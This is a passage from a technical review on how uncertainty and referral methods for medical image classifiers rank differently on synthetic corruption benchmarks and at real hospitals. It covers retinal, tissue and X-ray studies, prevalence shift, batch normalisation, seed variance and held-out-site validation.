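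Part of this collapse comes from the measure, AUC on retained cases. Suppose a network retains 100 photographs, 4 of them with disease, and gives two of those four a lower probability of disease than every healthy eye. Its accuracy can still be 98 percent, but its AUC is only 0.5. A few confident misses can therefore lower the AUC sharply, which makes it a useful measure if missed disease is the main concern. Accuracy rose for both methods when half the Indian photographs were referred, from 87.5 to 92.4 percent for the deep ensemble and from 86.2 to 87.6 percent for the single network.

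### The order of methods in the two countries

Band and colleagues also report the area under the curve of accuracy against referral rate. Subtracting this area from 100 gives the AURC in percent, apart from small differences in how the area is computed. The last column covers a second round of experiments, in which they tuned the methods differently.

| Method | AURC, US | AURC, India | AURC, India, after joint tuning |
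|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.1 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.5 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Dropout | 3.2 | 11.1 | 9.2 |
| Dropout ensemble | 2.7 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| Variational ensemble | 5.2 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| Radial variational | 17.6 | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| Radial ensemble | 16.6 | 19.2 | 5.4 |
| Rank-1 variational | 5.4 | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | 3.8 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
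| Function-space variational | 4.1 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Function-space ensemble | 3.4 | 9.1 | 5.7 |

The methods ranked differently in the United States and India. The rank agreement in AURC, calculated from the published values, is 0.36, and it falls to −0.10 without the two radial methods, which came last in both countries. With AUC on retained cases in place of accuracy, the agreement across all 12 methods is −0.20. The dropout ensemble ranked first in the United States but eighth in India, where its AURC was 11.0 percent, against 7.2 percent for the best method.

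The change in AURC comes mostly from worse ranking of cases and partly from worse classification. Referring cases at random would give an AURC about equal to the overall error rate. The dropout ensemble got 8.4 percent of the American photographs wrong and had an AURC of 2.7, much better than random referral. On the Indian photographs it got 12.4 percent wrong and had an AURC of 11.0, so its uncertainty scores hardly helped. The rank-1 ensemble made almost as many errors there, 11.7 percent, but its AURC was 7.2.

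Calibration held up somewhat better than referral. The rank agreement in ECE between the countries is 0.62, though the published values have only two decimals and several methods tie. Ensembling lowered the ECE on the Indian photographs for five of the six methods and left it unchanged for dropout. Standard variational inference improved most, from 0.13 to 0.06. This agrees with Roschewitz and colleagues, who used the same two photograph collections. Ensembling also improved AURC in India for every method except the radial one, but dropout gained only 0.1 points.

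When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian photographs to match the American mix of disease grades, referral improved slightly, but the order of the methods stayed about the same. Differences in disease frequency therefore do not explain the reversal. Differences in cameras and patients are more likely causes, but this benchmark cannot separate their effects.

### How tuning and preprocessing changed the order

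For the main results, the team tuned each method on American photographs only, choosing the settings with the highest AUC. In the second round, they added 733 Indian photographs to the tuning data, repeated so that they counted as much as the American ones, and chose settings by the area under the accuracy curve instead. The networks still trained only on American photographs.

The radial ensemble went from last to first in India, and its AURC fell from 19.2 to 5.4 percent. The deep ensemble went from third to ninth. The rank agreement between the two Indian orderings is 0.03, even though the methods and the test photographs are the same.

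The new criterion probably explains much of this improvement, at least for the radial methods, though the 733 Indian photographs may also have helped. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on where the network draws the line between disease and no disease. In the first round, the radial ensemble was right on only 74.2 percent of the American photographs, fewer than the 80.8 percent it would have got by calling every eye healthy. Its American AURC also fell from 16.6 to 5.6 percent in the second round. A method can therefore come last in a benchmark because the developers tuned it for a different measure from the one they reported.

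Preprocessing also affected the results. Before training, the software blurs each photograph to compute its local average colour, then subtracts that colour from the photograph. The deep ensemble's AUC in India at 70 percent referral was 67.4 percent with one blur setting and 82.2 percent with another. Methods in the main table often differ by less than that.

The same benchmark includes a manifestation shift, for which the researchers trained on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease. Dropout kept its lead. A single dropout network was 86.4 percent accurate before referral and 99.5 percent accurate after referring half the cases, compared with 74.4 and 93.2 percent for the ordinary network. The rank agreement in AURC between the ordinary test and this one is 0.59. Every photograph in the shifted set shows disease, though, so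 a network that leans towards predicting disease has an advantage it would not have in a real clinic. Dropout ranked first under one real shift and eighth under another, both with American training data, so calling a method "robust" without naming the shift can mislead.

### Bayesian methods on the WILDS collection

In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested a wider set of Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which training and test data come from different real settings. Three of the six are image classification tasks: wildlife camera photos of animals (iWildCam), satellite images of buildings and land (FMoW), and the RxRx1 cell images that Bungert and colleagues also used. The results apply only indirectly to hospitals, since RxRx1 is the only biomedical dataset and involves no patients.

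Seligmann and colleagues used a signed ECE, which drops the absolute value from the formula and so keeps the direction of each gap. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence. The ECE of 0.05 in the example with 200 photographs becomes −0.05, because the network was overconfident on half of them and well calibrated on the rest. The direction matters when referral uses a fixed threshold, because an overconfident model refers too few cases.

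On the three image tasks, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks, which fits their results on corruption benchmarks. But an ensemble mostly makes predictions less confident, and does not correct overconfidence by recognising unfamiliar images. Where the single networks were already well calibrated, the ensembles tended to become underconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added textures to ensembles.

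The ranking of the single-network methods changed from dataset to dataset. Variational inference on the last layer was better calibrated than dropout on the animal and satellite images but not on the cell images. A more elaborate version of variational inference was even better calibrated on the animal images but barely better than an ordinary network on the satellite images. On the cell images, nearly all the variational methods were much less accurate than the other methods.

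The Laplace approximation, applied to the last layer, was the best calibrated of the single-network methods on the animal photographs in iWildCam, but on the satellite and cell images it was overconfident and clearly less accurate than the others. Drawing more samples from its distribution over the weights raised the accuracy only slightly, which led Seligmann and colleagues to suspect the approximation itself. Although iWildCam is a real shift, results from it alone would have misled a team choosing a method.

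In their one corruption test, on CIFAR-10-C, they instead compared each method's predictions with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling procedure that approaches the exact Bayesian answer but takes too much computation for networks of useful size. The distance between two predictions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) are 0.2 apart. The Laplace approximation was only slightly closer to the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions than an ordinary network was. Single networks with dropout were closer than a deep ensemble.

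In the tests on real shifts, by contrast, ensembles did better than single networks. The last result does not reverse this ranking, because closeness to a Bayesian reference is not a measure of calibration, and other researchers have questioned how well the reference samples represent the exact Bayesian answer. It does show that a method can imitate the theoretical ideal on corrupted images without being the better choice under real shift.

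Ensembles also failed in one setting, where they were no more accurate than a single model on two text tasks with fine-tuned transformers. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members ended up at nearly the same solution because they all started from the same pretrained network. Roschewitz and colleagues built their medical ensembles from networks fine-tuned from several foundation models, which probably made the members more varied. A hospital that fine-tunes three copies of one foundation model may not get the same benefit.

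### Batch normalisation and the Camelyon17 hospitals

Seligmann and colleagues also tried some of the methods on Camelyon17, the tissue images from several hospitals, but left the dataset out of their main comparison. They found that batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, caused much of the performance loss at the new hospital.

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts an average from each internal signal and divides by a standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values in a consistent range. During training, it computes both numbers from each batch of images and keeps running averages of them, which it uses after training. Suppose a signal had an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at the training hospitals, and another laboratory's stain raises the average to 3.0. The layer still subtracts 2.0 and divides by 0.5, so the next layer receives values centred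 on 2 instead of 0. This error passes through the rest of the network, whichever method computes the uncertainty score.

A hospital using such a network would suffer this loss, but it is weak evidence about uncertainty methods, because a developer can often recover much of it by recomputing the stored averages on unlabelled images from the new hospital or by using a normalisation that stores none. If a comparison leaves the fault in place, it may not rank the methods usefully even on real images, since they all work with damaged predictions and the winner may be the one that happens to suit the damage.

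This problem affects how other results on Camelyon17 should be read. Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch. Four normally use batch normalisation and two, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt, do not, so the study's averages on this dataset combine networks with and without the problem. In the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues, the ranking on corrupted images matched the ranking at the held-out hospital for a transformer but not for a convolutional network. Batch normalisation may have contributed to this difference, but testing that directly would require repeating the comparison with the stored averages corrected.

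### Standing on corruptions and on hospital data

The table compares results on corruption benchmarks with results on hospital data. The corruption results for temperature scaling, ensembles, dropout and variational inference come from Ovadia and colleagues. The rankings on the retinal photographs are by AURC among 12 methods, before the joint tuning.

| Method | Standing on corrupted images | Standing on hospital data | Studies |
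|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Good under mild corruption, behind ensembles as it gets worse | Behind the same method with texture images, for single networks | Ovadia and colleagues; Roschewitz and colleagues |
| Temperature scaling with texture images | Not tested | At least as good as energy-based calibration for single networks; often harmful for ensembles | Roschewitz and colleagues |
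| Energy-based calibration | Led on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C | No better than temperature scaling with the same texture images | Roschewitz and colleagues |
| Density-aware calibration | Improved the leading method further | Better on mammograms, little change on chest X-rays, worse in some combinations on tissue | Roschewitz and colleagues |
| Deep ensemble | First in most comparisons | Better calibrated than single networks on all four tasks; fourth on American retinal photographs, third on Indian ones | Ovadia and colleagues; Roschewitz and colleagues; Band and colleagues |
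| Monte Carlo dropout | Between first and fifth, depending on dataset and measure | Second on American retinal photographs, ninth on Indian ones | Ovadia and colleagues; Band and colleagues |
| Variational inference | Third or fourth of seven on CIFAR-10; no result on ImageNet | Tenth on American retinal photographs, sixth on Indian ones | Ovadia and colleagues; Band and colleagues |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | Slightly closer to the Bayesian reference than an ordinary network | No hospital test; overconfident on RxRx1 cell images | Seligmann and colleagues |

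## Why the rankings differ

An uncertainty method may rank differently on corrupted images and at a hospital for at least four reasons. A new hospital changes more than pixel values. Noise harms certain methods through a mechanism that a new scanner may not trigger. Researchers sometimes measure different things on corrupted and hospital images. Rankings also change by chance when experiments include few training runs and few hospitals. Experiments or calculations have shown each of these effects, but how much each contributes to a particular reversal is mostly inferred.

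### What a corruption test holds fixed

The shifts that Castro and colleagues distinguish call for different remedies, and software corruption produces only the first.

| What can differ | Corruption test | New hospital | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the image records the anatomy, $P(X \mid Z)$ | Yes | Yes | Align the images and standardise their intensities |
| The mix of patients, $P(Z)$ | No | Yes | Often none needed, if the training data cover the new patients |
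| How common the disease is, $P(Y)$ | No | Yes | Reweight by the new frequency |
| The forms the disease takes, $P(Z \mid Y)$ | No | Yes | None without strong assumptions |
| How graders assign labels, $P(Y \mid X)$ | No | Yes | Regrade some or all of the images |

Corruption tests keep each image's original label, even when a person might have labelled the corrupted image differently. To tell whether the disease or the image causes a label, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A tumour outline that a radiologist drew on the scan would change, but a biopsy result would not. Retinal grades come from people looking at photographs, so a grader who saw a heavily blurred copy might have given another grade or rejected the photograph. At high severity, some of the errors a corruption test counts are therefore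 on images that no reader could have graded correctly.

Synthetic corruptions also cannot fully correct for how research images were selected. Research collections often leave out noisy or low-contrast scans, and a benchmark designer can imitate those by corrupting clean ones. But a skin-lesion collection with biopsy labels contains only lesions that looked suspicious enough to biopsy, and corrupting those images does not add patients whose lesions looked less suspicious.

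A change in how common the disease is can do a lot of damage without altering a single pixel. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent (it finds 90 percent of the people with the disease) and a specificity of 90 percent (it clears 90 percent of the people without it). If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 80 of the other 800. Of its 260 positive calls, 69 percent are right. At a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 45 of them and 95 healthy people, so only 32 percent of its positive calls are right. In general,

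$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive call}) = \frac{\text{sens} \cdot \pi}{\text{sens} \cdot \pi + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - \pi)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of patients with the disease. The overall accuracy is 90 percent at both clinics, which hides the problem. A model that learned at the first clinic to attach a confidence of 0.69 to its positive calls is badly overconfident about them at the second, while its negative calls are right slightly more often than before (99.4 percent against 97.3).

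The same change can reverse the ranking of two uncertainty methods. In another invented example, both methods use this classifier and refer 10 percent of its correct predictions. Method A also refers 90 percent of the missed cases of disease and 50 percent of the false alarms. Method B refers 60 percent of the missed cases and 70 percent of the false alarms. The developers test both methods on 2,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, because many research datasets have balanced classes.

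| | Half have the disease | 5 percent have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases and false alarms before referral | 100 and 100 | 10 and 190 |
| Errors among retained cases, method A | 60 (3.6%) | 96 (5.6%) |
| Errors among retained cases, method B | 70 (4.1%) | 61 (3.6%) |

Method A does better in development, but method B does better in the clinic because nearly all the errors there are false alarms. A clinician who worries mainly about missed disease might still prefer A, which leaves 1 missed case among the retained patients, compared with 4 for B.

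Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, isolated the effect of class frequency across 30 medical classification tasks, including X-rays, retinal photographs and endoscopy. They held back 30 percent of each dataset and drew test sets from it in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. Everything else about the images stayed the same. Calibration error grew with the imbalance, and decision thresholds tuned on balanced data were no longer the best.

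Temperature scaling did not solve the problem, because a rarer disease requires lowering the probability of disease in every image. The method that worked adds a constant to each class's raw output and weights each class by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. It kept the calibration error close to zero throughout, even when the estimated frequencies were slightly wrong, and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25 percent compared with no recalibration. It requires an estimate of how common each class is at the new site, but no labelled images from there. It assumes that the disease looks the same at both sites and causes the label.

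In a two-class task, this correction multiplies the odds of disease by a constant, which is 0.21 when prevalence falls from 20 to 5 percent. If two images have disease probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, the model's confidence is 0.69 for both. After the correction, the probabilities are 0.32 and 0.09, the model classifies both images as healthy, and its confidence is 0.68 for the first and 0.91 for the second. The two images were tied in the referral queue before the correction and now have different places in it.

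Godau and colleagues demonstrated that changes in disease frequency alone disrupt calibration and thresholds, but they did not compare uncertainty methods. The claim that these changes also reorder the methods at real hospitals is an inference, and the one direct check in the studies above is evidence against it. When Band and colleagues resampled the Indian retinal photographs to match the American mix of grades, the order barely changed. Changes in the forms of disease have somewhat better support as a cause, since Bungert and colleagues' clearest reversal occurred on types of skin lesion absent from training. But nobody has varied the lesion types while keeping the clinics and cameras the same.

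### Weights that only noise brings into play

Bayesian networks can be more accurate than ordinary ones on clean images but less accurate on corrupted ones. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared networks whose weights they sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a near-exact Bayesian method, with networks trained in the ordinary way, which finds a single set of weights and penalises large ones. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary one. On heavily pixelated copies, the Bayesian network was 44 percent accurate and the ordinary one 69 percent.

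The cause is easiest to see in handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight, and a weight multiplied by zero has no effect on any prediction, so the data give no information about it. Write $w$ for such a weight and $W'$ for all the others. Then

$$p(w, W' \mid \text{data}) = p(w)\, p(W' \mid \text{data}) .$$

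The distribution of $w$ after training is the same as its prior, so each sampled network has a random value for $w$. Ordinary training drives $w$ to zero because only the penalty on large weights acts on it. If noise then makes the corner pixels non-zero, the ordinary network ignores them, while each sampled network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result on.

Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel the error, because most networks replace negative sums with zero before the next layer. If the noise adds 0.5 to a sum of zero in one sampled network and subtracts 0.5 in another, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, which average to 0.25 instead of 0.

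The problem extends to any fixed linear relation between pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have equal values in the training images, and the best predictions require their two weights to add up to 1. Ordinary training gives the smallest such weights, 0.5 and 0.5. A sampled network might, in an exaggerated case, have weights of 3 and −2. If both pixels have the value 0.6, each network computes 0.6. If noise changes the values to 0.7 and 0.5, the ordinary network still computes 0.6, but the sampled one computes 1.1.

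A scanner change need not cause this. A scanner that makes every image brighter raises both pixels to, say, 0.8, and both networks compute 0.8. The two pixels remain equal, so the difference between the weights still has no effect. Noise changes each pixel separately and breaks every such relation. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the digits along chosen directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, noise hardly affected the ordinary network's performance but made the Bayesian network perform worse. Along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

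Convolutional networks process small patches, so only the relations within a patch matter. Shifting a digit sideways doesn't change the patches, and the Bayesian convolutional network performed well under this shift.

Hospitals rarely use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo because it takes so much computation, so it matters which faster methods have the same weakness. Deep ensembles, which average several ordinary networks, largely avoid it, and Monte Carlo dropout also stays close to ordinary training. Standard variational inference avoids it only partly. In the two-pixel example, its independent bell curves can keep the sum of the weights near 1 only if both curves are narrow, which also limits the difference between the weights. It has no such protection with pixels that are always zero. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a small network on handwritten digits.

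| Test images | Ordinary training | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Change of scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
| Stripes | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |

Variational inference trails ordinary training by 8 points under noise but leads it by 18 under a change of brightness, so its rank depends on how many noise and lighting corruptions a benchmark includes. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did badly under the brightness change because brightening a digit gives its black corners a non-zero value. A scanner with a lighter background could have a similar effect on medical images that always have a black border, which limits the argument about scanners.

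Izmailov and colleagues also tested changes that did not come from corruption software. Convolutional Bayesian networks trained on handwritten digits were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones on photographs of house numbers, so changing the source of the images can also break relations present in the training data. The Bayesian network was more accurate than the ordinary one in another test, where ten pixels in the training digits always revealed the correct answer but the test digits lacked this clue. Accuracy was 64.3 percent for the Bayesian convolutional network, 48.6 percent for the ordinary one and 73.0 percent for an ensemble. Losing such a clue is a risk in medicine, for example when one hospital's images carry a mark that happens to go with the disease.

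The mechanism has a mathematical proof and is supported by experiments with small networks on images of digits and everyday objects. Izmailov and colleagues tested no medical images, so its role in hospitals is inferred. It also explains little about reversals in the ranking of softmax scores, dropout and ensembles. It is a more plausible explanation when variational inference does poorly on noisy images and better elsewhere. Real shifts can also cause failures of their own, such as the batch-normalisation problem that Seligmann and colleagues found in tissue images from new hospitals.

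### Two measures can give two winners

Some apparent reversals come from comparing calibration on one test with the ranking of cases on another. Temperature scaling shows this most clearly, because in a two-class task it leaves the order of cases unchanged. The confidence depends only on the gap $g$ between the two raw outputs,

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}} ,$$

and it rises with $g$ for any positive temperature $T$. The table shows four invented images.

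| Gap between outputs | Prediction | Confidence, $T = 1$ | Confidence, $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | Right | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1 | Right | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The accuracy is 0.75. With all four images in one bin, the ECE is 0.14 at a temperature of 1 and 0.01 at a temperature of 2. The AURC is 0.15 at both temperatures because the wrong prediction stays third in the confidence ranking. Because the metrics differ, a study that ranks the two versions by ECE on corrupted images finds a clear winner and a study that ranks them by AURC at a hospital finds a tie, even if nothing about the hospital affects the result.

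With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change the order in which images rank by confidence. For example, a three-class network might give one image raw outputs of 2, 1.5 and −10, and another 1.2, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their confidence values are 0.622 and 0.624, so the second image ranks higher. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.56 and 0.48, so the first ranks higher. Temperature scaling could therefore affect AURC on the five-grade retinal scale but not in the two-class version of the task.

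This part of the explanation follows from the formulas, so it needs no experiment. It also means that readers cannot simply combine the studies in the earlier sections. Ovadia and colleagues ranked methods by ECE and Brier score, as Roschewitz and colleagues did on hospital data, while Bungert and colleagues used AURC. If a method ranks high in one study and low in another, the cause may be the metric rather than the shift.

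Another common measure is out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, or how well a score separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Jaeger and colleagues objected to judging referral scores this way. For example, a classifier might get 10 of 100 images from a new hospital wrong. A score that gives all 100 the same value, higher than that of any familiar image, is a perfect detector. But if the hospital refers half of the 100 images by this score, it catches about 5 of the 10 errors, no more than it would by choosing images at random.

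Wong, Christensen and colleagues found such a split in fetal ultrasound in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their main classifier identifies which part of the fetus an image shows: abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They trained it on one private collection, along with three other classifiers that recognise the scanner, the type of ultrasound image and the mother's body-mass group. They used eight uncertainty methods and five random seeds for each of the four tasks, which gave 160 models. They then tested on a second collection from another site with similar scanners, and on images from African clinics with fewer resources and less advanced machines. The anatomy classifier's accuracy fell from the first collection to the second and fell again on the African images.

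The scanner classifiers' uncertainty scores were the best at telling the new sites' images from the old ones with almost every uncertainty method. But when Wong and colleagues used each classifier's scores to decide which cases the anatomy classifier should leave to a person, the scanner classifiers' scores generally did worse than the anatomy classifier's own. This is probably because learning to tell scanners apart makes a network sensitive to texture and noise, which reveal an unfamiliar scanner but not whether the anatomy classifier has made a mistake.

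The kind of unfamiliarity mattered as well. On images from the original site that showed other parts of the body, the anatomy classifier's scores were by far the best detectors. On such images from the second site, the scanner classifier's scores were slightly better, perhaps because some of those images came from different probes. The study shows on real shift that better detection does not guarantee better referral, but it mainly compares classifiers trained for different tasks, whereas most benchmarks compare uncertainty methods for a single task.

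*Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) covers more methods but has no data from a second hospital. It compares 13 uncertainty methods on a small convolutional network and a small transformer, with five training runs each. Its unfamiliar images are ordinary X-rays with software-added noise, motion blur, dark edges and blocked-out areas, strong enough to lower the classifier's AUC by about 20 percent.

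| Task | Measure | Range of results |
|---|---|---|
| Separate altered from unaltered X-rays | AUC | 0.55 to 0.99 |
| Find labels that experts marked as uncertain | AUC | Mostly 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Separate wrong from correct predictions | AUC | Mostly 0.70 to 0.75 |
| Refer the most uncertain cases | Area under the accuracy-coverage curve | Mostly 0.82 to 0.84 |
| Match confidence to accuracy | ECE | Mostly below 0.04 |

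The choice of method made a large difference to detecting altered images (first row) but very little to referral (fourth row), so a researcher who saw only one of these rows would misjudge how much the choice matters.

Some methods also ranked differently from task to task. With the convolutional network, SWAG, which fits a bell curve to the network's weights from late in training, scored above 0.9 on detection but was clearly worse than most methods at separating wrong from correct predictions. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities, also scored above 0.9 on detection with that network, but its ECE was about 0.4, while nearly all the others were below 0.04. Ensembles stayed near the top on most tasks, so the choice of measure matters less for a team that can run them.

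For the first four tasks, Baur and colleagues computed total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for each method and reported whichever did best. A clinic has to choose the score before it sees the results, so these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would perform in practice, more so for methods whose three scores differ. The benchmark shows, on one hospital's images, that different methods can do best on a corruption test of detection and a test of referral. It cannot show whether either ranking would hold at another hospital.

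### Few training runs and few hospitals

If two methods are equally good and each has an even chance of coming out ahead at any hospital, the chance that one of them wins at all three of three hospitals is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4} .$$

If one method beats another at all three sites, that is weak evidence of a real difference between them. With six sites, the chance that one of two equally good methods wins at every site falls to about 3 percent. This calculation assumes that the results at different sites are independent. They are not if the researchers trained each method once and tested the same network everywhere, since a lucky training run can then help at every site.

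Rankings can also reverse by chance. If two methods are equally good, a corruption test and a hospital test will rank them in opposite orders half the time. If nine methods are equally good, the one that ranks first on corrupted images will also rank first at the hospital only one time in nine. Low rank agreement therefore doesn't show that corruption benchmarks are misleading unless the methods really differ in quality.

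Training is partly random. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compared 50 copies of a ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. The standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.1 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.2 on the unaltered photographs of ObjectNet, 0.8 on photographs with strongly reduced contrast, and 2.4 on the most heavily pixelated photographs. Accuracy therefore varied more under severe corruption than under a natural shift, so a corruption ranking based on single training runs can be less reliable than a natural-shift ranking. The copies that did best on one corruption were not reliably the best on another, so averaging over many corruptions should remove some of the noise.

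The same research included ten classifiers for diabetic retinopathy that differed only in the seed of their last training stage. They were tested on images from four types of camera in the training data and from a fifth that was not. AUC varied more between the classifiers on the fifth camera than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Two of the classifiers had nearly identical calibration on each of the four known cameras and clearly different calibration on the fifth. A study that had labelled these two as different methods would have reported a difference in robustness, even though only the seed differed.

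Small test sets also make rankings uncertain. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference. In the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median gap in accuracy was one point. The estimated probability that the top-ranked method was not really better than the second was above 5 percent in 86 percent of these papers and above 30 percent in 58 percent. Confirming a one-point gap would take at least eight times as many images as the median test set had. The researchers had to estimate from other data how often two models get the same cases right, but their conclusion held over a range of assumptions.

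More images would not remove the randomness of training. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added it to the calculation. For segmentation, the variance of the difference between methods A and B becomes

$$SE^2 + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2 ,$$

where $SE$ is the uncertainty from the finite test set and each $\delta$ is the standard deviation of a method's results across seeds. $SE$ shrinks as the test set grows, but the other two terms do not. With a $\delta$ of one point, a one-point gap between two single networks is unreliable at any test-set size, and their simulations required gaps of more than three points.

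The formula also gives the chance that the better of two methods ranks lower. Suppose one method is truly a point better than the other both on corrupted images and at the hospital, $\delta$ is one point for each, and both test sets are large enough that $SE$ is negligible. The last column is calculated as if the two tests were independent.

| Training runs averaged per method | Better method loses a given test | The two tests disagree about the winner |
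|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 36% |
| 3 | 11% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% |

Bungert and colleagues ran each method three times. With that many runs, one comparison in five would show a reversal even though the same method is better in both places. For the heavily pixelated photographs, where the spread is 2.4 points, the better method would come out worse in 38 percent of single-run tests.

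These figures depend on the value of $\delta$, which Sanchez and colleagues took from studies with small test sets, where the spread ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. They expect the spread to be smaller on larger test sets, though it may remain large within subgroups such as one hospital's patients. Their figures are for accuracy, AUC and Dice scores, and the spread of AURC or ECE may differ.

The retinal experiment shows that the random seed alone can change calibration on a new camera. Few of the studies report enough runs to show how many of the published reversals have this cause, so the number can only be inferred. Chance is a good explanation where methods are within a point of each other, but a poor one for a gap as large as the one between Jaeger and colleagues' transformer with and without dropout at the held-out hospital. Training more copies of each model would help separate the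 causes, because reversals due to the seed would fade as the number of runs grew, while those due to disease frequency, noise or the choice of measure would persist.

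## Testing on held-out sites and later time periods

A test on real images shows how uncertainty scores will behave at a new hospital only if the test images differ from the source data in the same way the new hospital's images will. That depends on whether the developers split their data at random, by hospital or by date.

### Why a random split is not enough

In a random split, developers shuffle the patients and put, say, 80 percent into training and 20 percent into testing, so every scanner, grader and year appears in both sets in about the same proportions. If the network relies on a quirk of one scanner, it does as well on the test patients as on the training patients, because that scanner imaged both groups.

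*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that learned to detect hip fractures from radiographs taken at several sites. It had an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set of 5,970 radiographs. The AUC fell to 0.67 among patients matched for age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when the scanner and the priority of the order were also matched. The network had apparently learned which scanners and orders go with fractures. The random split could not reveal this because the same association held in the training and test sets. At a hospital that images everyone on one scanner, the scanner would no longer help predict fractures, but the network might remain just as confident.

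Splitting by image instead of by patient is an even weaker test. In Camelyon17, which has tissue images from five hospitals, the 302,436 training patches come from only 30 slides. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that the standard test set for the training hospitals comes from the same 30 slides. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network classified 96.6 percent of the patches in that test set correctly, but only 78.7 and 67.3 percent at the two other hospitals.

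Steyerberg wants researchers to abolish random splitting. In *Validation in prediction research*, he simulated test sets of different sizes for a model with a true AUC of 0.8. With 10 patients, 3 of whom had the outcome, the model separated the two groups perfectly in 15 percent of the simulations and did worse than chance in 5 percent. With 100 patients who had the outcome, 95 percent of the AUCs lay between 0.75 and 0.85, and with 500 they lay between 0.78 and 0.82. He concludes that small test sets are misleading and recommends including at least 100 patients with the outcome. For very large datasets, he considers the average performance already well known and recommends measuring how it varies between settings.

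His argument about large datasets assumes more than 100,000 outcomes and fewer than 100 predictors. An image network has millions of weights and can memorise its training images, so a random split by patient is still a useful check for memorisation.

The rule of 100 outcomes is also a rough guide for testing uncertainty scores. Measuring how well a score separates errors from correct predictions requires enough errors, which are usually the rarer group. If a classifier gets 5 percent of cases wrong, it takes about 2,000 test cases to collect 100 errors, and a separate estimate for each hospital requires about that many cases from each.

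### One held-out site

In the simplest test on a new hospital, the developers first set aside all the data from one hospital. They train the network, choose the uncertainty method and fix every setting on data from the other hospitals, then run the frozen system once on the data they set aside.

Testing on a held-out hospital measures the combined effect of everything that differs there, including scanners, patients, disease frequency and grading rules. It does not show which of these caused a change, or how much the next hospital will differ. The two outside hospitals in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* are 11 points apart. If the patches were independent, sampling error would account for less than half a point at either one. A team with access to only one would have had a precise number but no warning that the other was so different.

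The choice of test hospital therefore affects the result. In *WILDS*, the benchmark that includes Camelyon17, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested on the hospital whose patches looked most different from the others. That suits a benchmark meant to be hard, but the result is not an estimate for a typical hospital.

Performance may also drop at the held-out site because its cases are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues propose controlling for this by replacing part of the training data with data from the new site, keeping the total amount the same, and testing on the rest of the new site's data. If performance recovers, the shift caused the loss. On the RxRx1 cell images, accuracy was 6 points lower on new batches than on familiar ones, but the loss from the shift, measured with this control, was 9.9 points. The same comparison would work for AURC, though it needs enough labelled images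 from the new site for both training and testing.

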